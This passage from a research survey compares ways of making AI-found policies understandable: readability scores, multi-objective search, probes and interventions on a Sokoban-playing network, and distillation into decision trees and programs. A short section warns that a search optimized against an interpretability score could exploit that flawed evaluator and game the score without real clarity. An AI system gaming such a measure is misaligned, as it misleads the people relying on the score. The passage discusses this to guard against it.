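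A single readability score can also hide differences in what is wrong with the code. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, built a formula that agreed with human labels of readable or unreadable code in 77.5% of cases. They used it to compare code by people and by language models on 2,735 tasks, and the two scored about the same. But when they read samples, they found different faults. The people's code more often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style, while the models' code was more often needlessly complicated or had comments that only repeated the code. Needless complexity is the more serious fault in evolved code, which language models write, because adding a missing comment is easier than simplifying a convoluted rule.

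All these ratings measure how readable people think ordinary software is, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone could predict what a policy would do. None of Wang and Barr's 11 measurements tests whether a comment is true, so their formula would miss the misleading comments in the evolved driving program.

### Can a search select for simplicity?

A search can select for any property that can be measured as a number. Parsimony pressure and FunSearch's choice of parents both favour short programs, and DataDIVER favours low Halstead effort. A more flexible approach is to treat simplicity as a second goal and let the search return several programs that balance it differently against performance.

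Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*, did this with MEoH, an extension of EoH. They note that earlier searches neglected criteria such as complexity and readability, but the second criterion in their main experiments is running time. MEoH compares heuristics by dominance. One heuristic dominates another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. These are average results on bin packing lists with a capacity of 100:

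| Heuristic from | Bins above the lower bound | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2.239% | 66.2 |
| EoH | 0.560% | 169.8 |
| MEoH, best packing | 0.706% | 20.0 |
| MEoH, fastest | 4.326% | 6.5 |

The best MEoH heuristic dominates the one from FunSearch. The EoH heuristic packs slightly better than MEoH's, but MEoH's is more than eight times as fast, so neither dominates the other. During the search, a heuristic loses points for every other heuristic that dominates it, and more points if their code is similar. An unusual program can therefore survive for a while even if it is not yet competitive.

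The search could easily use Halstead effort or a readability score instead of running time. It would then return programs ranging from the simplest to the best performing, and a person could read them before choosing one. With parsimony pressure, someone has to set the penalty for length before seeing any results. One danger is that a program at the extreme of the range may perform no better than a simple existing one. The fastest heuristic, in the last row of the table, packs no better than BestFit did in FunSearch's tests on similar data, and BestFit is a single line of code that is easy to understand.

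Running time is a poor measure of simplicity. Kohler and colleagues could use it only after unfolding every policy into the same plain form. In ordinary Python, a heuristic may be fast because it calls an efficient library routine, so its speed doesn't indicate how hard its rule is to understand.

Another option is to limit program size from the start. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, searched for programs that schedule factory jobs by switching between five well-known rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. They allowed at most four levels of if-statements because large programs are hard to understand, and accepted that more deeply nested programs might perform better. On the largest benchmark, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules took 1.02% longer than the best known, compared with 7.06% for a PPO network choosing among the same rules.

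The limit on depth guarantees that a person can work out each choice by hand. But every condition in the printed example is a weighted sum of five quantities, and the limit does not explain weights such as −1.84 and 0.79. Hu, Zhang and Baier had ChatGPT explain the program and did not test it on people.

### When the measure becomes the target

Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as the goal of a search. A system optimized for the score might break the rule against dictating code, and its explanations would then give the reconstructor the program in a form no person could use. This would be another case of evaluator exploitation, with the interpretability measure as the flawed evaluator.

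The other measures can have the same problem. A search for short programs may well find something like the day-of-week program, which would have scored well on most of the older readability formulas. A search for few operations can replace a clear sequence of steps with one unexplained constant. A language model that grades simplicity, as AlphaEvolve allows, may give 18 out of 20 to code that people dislike. Each measure is more trustworthy when the search did not optimise for it.

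Bashir and colleagues suggest using LINT to compare versions of a search method during development, without using the score in the search itself. The same separation would work for other measures. For example, a search could minimise Halstead effort, and researchers could then ask people who had never seen the programs to predict their outputs. If effort fell but the predictions got no better, the search would have improved the score without making the programs easier to understand.

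## What researchers have read out of neural policies

A neural policy is hard to read, but researchers can examine the activity inside a trained network, or train a decision tree or a short program to imitate the network. The most detailed studies of network activity are of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent on a small grid has to push four boxes onto four target squares. To play well, it has to look many moves ahead, because it can't pull boxes and a single careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level impossible to finish.

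The studies use DRC, a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. It learns only from rewards, without being given a model of what its moves will do.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters for two billion steps. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. Each of the nine passes through a layer applies about 110,000 weights at each of 100 squares, so a single move takes roughly 100 million multiplications, too many for anyone to simulate the network by hand.

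### Probing for a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a separate DRC network and tested whether it plans. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a specific piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the activity contains that information in an accessible form.

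For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square, and it had 160 weights, 32 for each answer. Since 160 weights are far too few to solve a level, the network must already have computed most of what the probe predicted. Probes trained on the picture of the level did much worse.

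The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves, drawn as arrows on the grid, mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes a longer route replaces a blocked one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions improved during the wait.

In the network from 2024, a similar probe predicted more than 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. But a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. The probe for the agent's own path was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 72.3%, yet changing the activity it relied on redirected the agent as intended only 7.1% of the time.

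### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the stored numbers at squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. This change, called an intervention, counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

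| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes detect, although the levels were hand-made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single box movements on difficult standard levels and succeeded in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

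Their probes also helped to explain why the agent starts some levels by walking in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points of reward with every step. The agent's plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Giving the network six steps to run before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to circle to gain computing time, which a person would be unlikely to guess from watching it play.

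### From the plan to the mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how the 2024 network builds its plan. The three layers store 96 numbers for each square of the grid. The values of one of these numbers across all squares form a map called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand.

| What the channel represents | Channels |
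|---|---|
| Future path of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future paths in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

A channel for "box right", for instance, is active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Once the researchers knew this, they could read much of the planning method from the weights that connect the channels:

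1. Filters that detect boxes and targets start short paths beside them.
2. Other filters extend each path one square at a time, and favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative activity. The same filters carry it back along a blocked path and erase the path, so that another can grow.
4. If paths leave a square in different directions, each weakens the others until only the strongest remains.

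Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step on a level where a path ran into a wall. When they made the negative activity at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They also tested the channel labels by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

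### What the explanation predicts and what it leaves out

The mechanism suggests that the network prefers whichever path connects first, which is usually the shortest. To test whether length or order of connection determined the choice, the researchers gave the network two unfinished plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The reward function penalizes every step, so someone who had read only the reward function would have expected the shorter path both times.

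The explanation also let the researchers repair a failure on zigzag levels of 16 × 16 squares or more, where the network's activity faded before a long path was complete. Multiplying the weights that update the channels by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 × 25, though larger factors could make the plan chaotic. This edit is cruder than changing a constant in a program, but it relies on the same kind of understanding.

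Much of the behaviour remains unexplained. The researchers do not know what makes the network leave one box and work on another, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Their labels are also approximate. A simple model that predicted the box channels' activity from the labelled features reached a correlation of only 0.66, which they consider a lower bound. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing several plans, but the later paper describes competing paths and a mechanism that selects between them.

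Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The Sokoban results are somewhat protected from this problem because the mutual weakening of rival paths was absent early in training and appeared by about 19 million steps. The researchers also found similar structures in four more DRC networks trained separately. However, all these networks have the same design and play the same game.

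It is unclear how far such work can extend to much larger networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now gives less priority to its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, and more to research likely to help safety work within 18 months. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Both write mainly about language and image models rather than control policies.

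### Copying a network into a decision tree

Researchers can also train a simpler model to do a network's job instead of explaining the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. Kohler and colleagues later used this kind of imitation to produce their small policies.

Simply recording the network's play and fitting a tree to it works badly. As soon as the tree makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that the network never got into, and for which it has no example to copy. VIPER therefore repeats four steps:

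1. Let the current tree play, and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. Look up which action the network would take in each of those states.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and draw a training set that favours states where a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set.

VIPER trains decision trees to imitate a neural network, and it samples each state in proportion to how much reward a mistake there could lose. This is the difference between the expected future reward of the network's action and that of the worst action. If the network chooses the first of three actions worth 100, 99 and 98, the difference is 2. If they are worth 100, 90 and 10, it is 90, so VIPER draws the second state 45 times as often. The tree can then use its limited number of branches where the choice of action matters most. At the end, VIPER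 keeps the tree that performs best.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched their networks' perfect scores on cart-pole, the Atari game Pong and a simplified version of Pong. In both versions of Pong, the trees received quantities such as the ball's position and speed instead of the screen image.

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In the simplified Pong, they checked whether there was any starting state, within a continuous range, from which the tree would lose. They found one, even though the tree had a perfect score in play, and making the paddle slightly longer removed the fault. A proof like this gives more certainty than any number of test games, and nobody has to understand the tree to rely on it. But it covers only the property the researchers specified, and it needs an exact model of the game, which they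 did not have for Atari Pong.

On other tasks, copying a network into a tree loses more performance. *MoËT* (2019) increased the depth of VIPER's trees until their performance stopped improving, and found that a combination of several trees did better on Lunar Lander. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance, so a person may have to read a larger tree than necessary. One of Qian and colleagues' trees matched most of its network's choices on Lunar Lander but still played badly.

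### Copying a network into a program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) instead copied a network into a program that drives a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. A person first writes a template, called a sketch, that limits which programs the search may consider. The search tries small changes to the current program, tunes the constants, and keeps the version whose outputs are closest to the network's. Like VIPER, it keeps adding situations that the program itself encounters to those used for this comparison.

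The template for the car allowed if-statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard type of controller that responds to the gap between a measurement and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the rate of change. The search found this rule for the accelerator, shown here with simpler notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
else:                                          target = 0.40
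accelerator = 3.97  * (target - engine_speed)
            + 0.01  * (sum of the last five gaps)
            + 48.79 * (previous engine_speed - engine_speed)
```

The network received readings from 29 sensors, but this rule uses only two. With a steady gap of 0.04, the first term contributes 0.159 and the second only 0.002. If the engine speed rises by 0.01 in one step, the third term subtracts 0.488, so the rule mainly resists sudden changes in engine speed. The condition in the first line is so narrow that the car will probably rarely meet it.

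Verma and colleagues report that their programs did not perform as well as the neural policies. But the programs could complete a lap, and they drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred more easily to new tracks. The network was still essential, because searching for a program by reward alone worked poorly.

### Compared with reading a short program

Interpreting the Sokoban network took far more work than reading the 59-line lander program would. The researchers had to train probes, inspect 96 channels and run thousands of interventions to find out roughly what the network represents. In the lander program, a variable name and a few lines of arithmetic usually show this, and a reader can trace the printed excerpt in seconds. Reading the code also gives more certainty, because it determines exactly which action follows from a given state, whereas interventions on the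 network's box channels redirected the agent as intended 86.3% of the time.

Copying a network takes much less human work because it is automatic. But a copy used only to explain the network may produce different actions from the network in a new situation. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the copy in place of the network, if they accept any loss of performance.

These comparisons are unfair because the Sokoban network's task is much harder. The lander program receives eight numbers and reacts mainly to the craft's current state, while the network starts from a picture and plans dozens of moves ahead. A fair test would compare an evolved program with a well-studied network that performs equally well on the same task.

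Ordinary code for Sokoban may not be easy to predict either. Taufeeque and colleagues also solved levels with A*, a classic search algorithm, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. Anyone who knows the algorithm can explain why it finds a shortest solution, but they would still have to run it to learn which moves it will choose.
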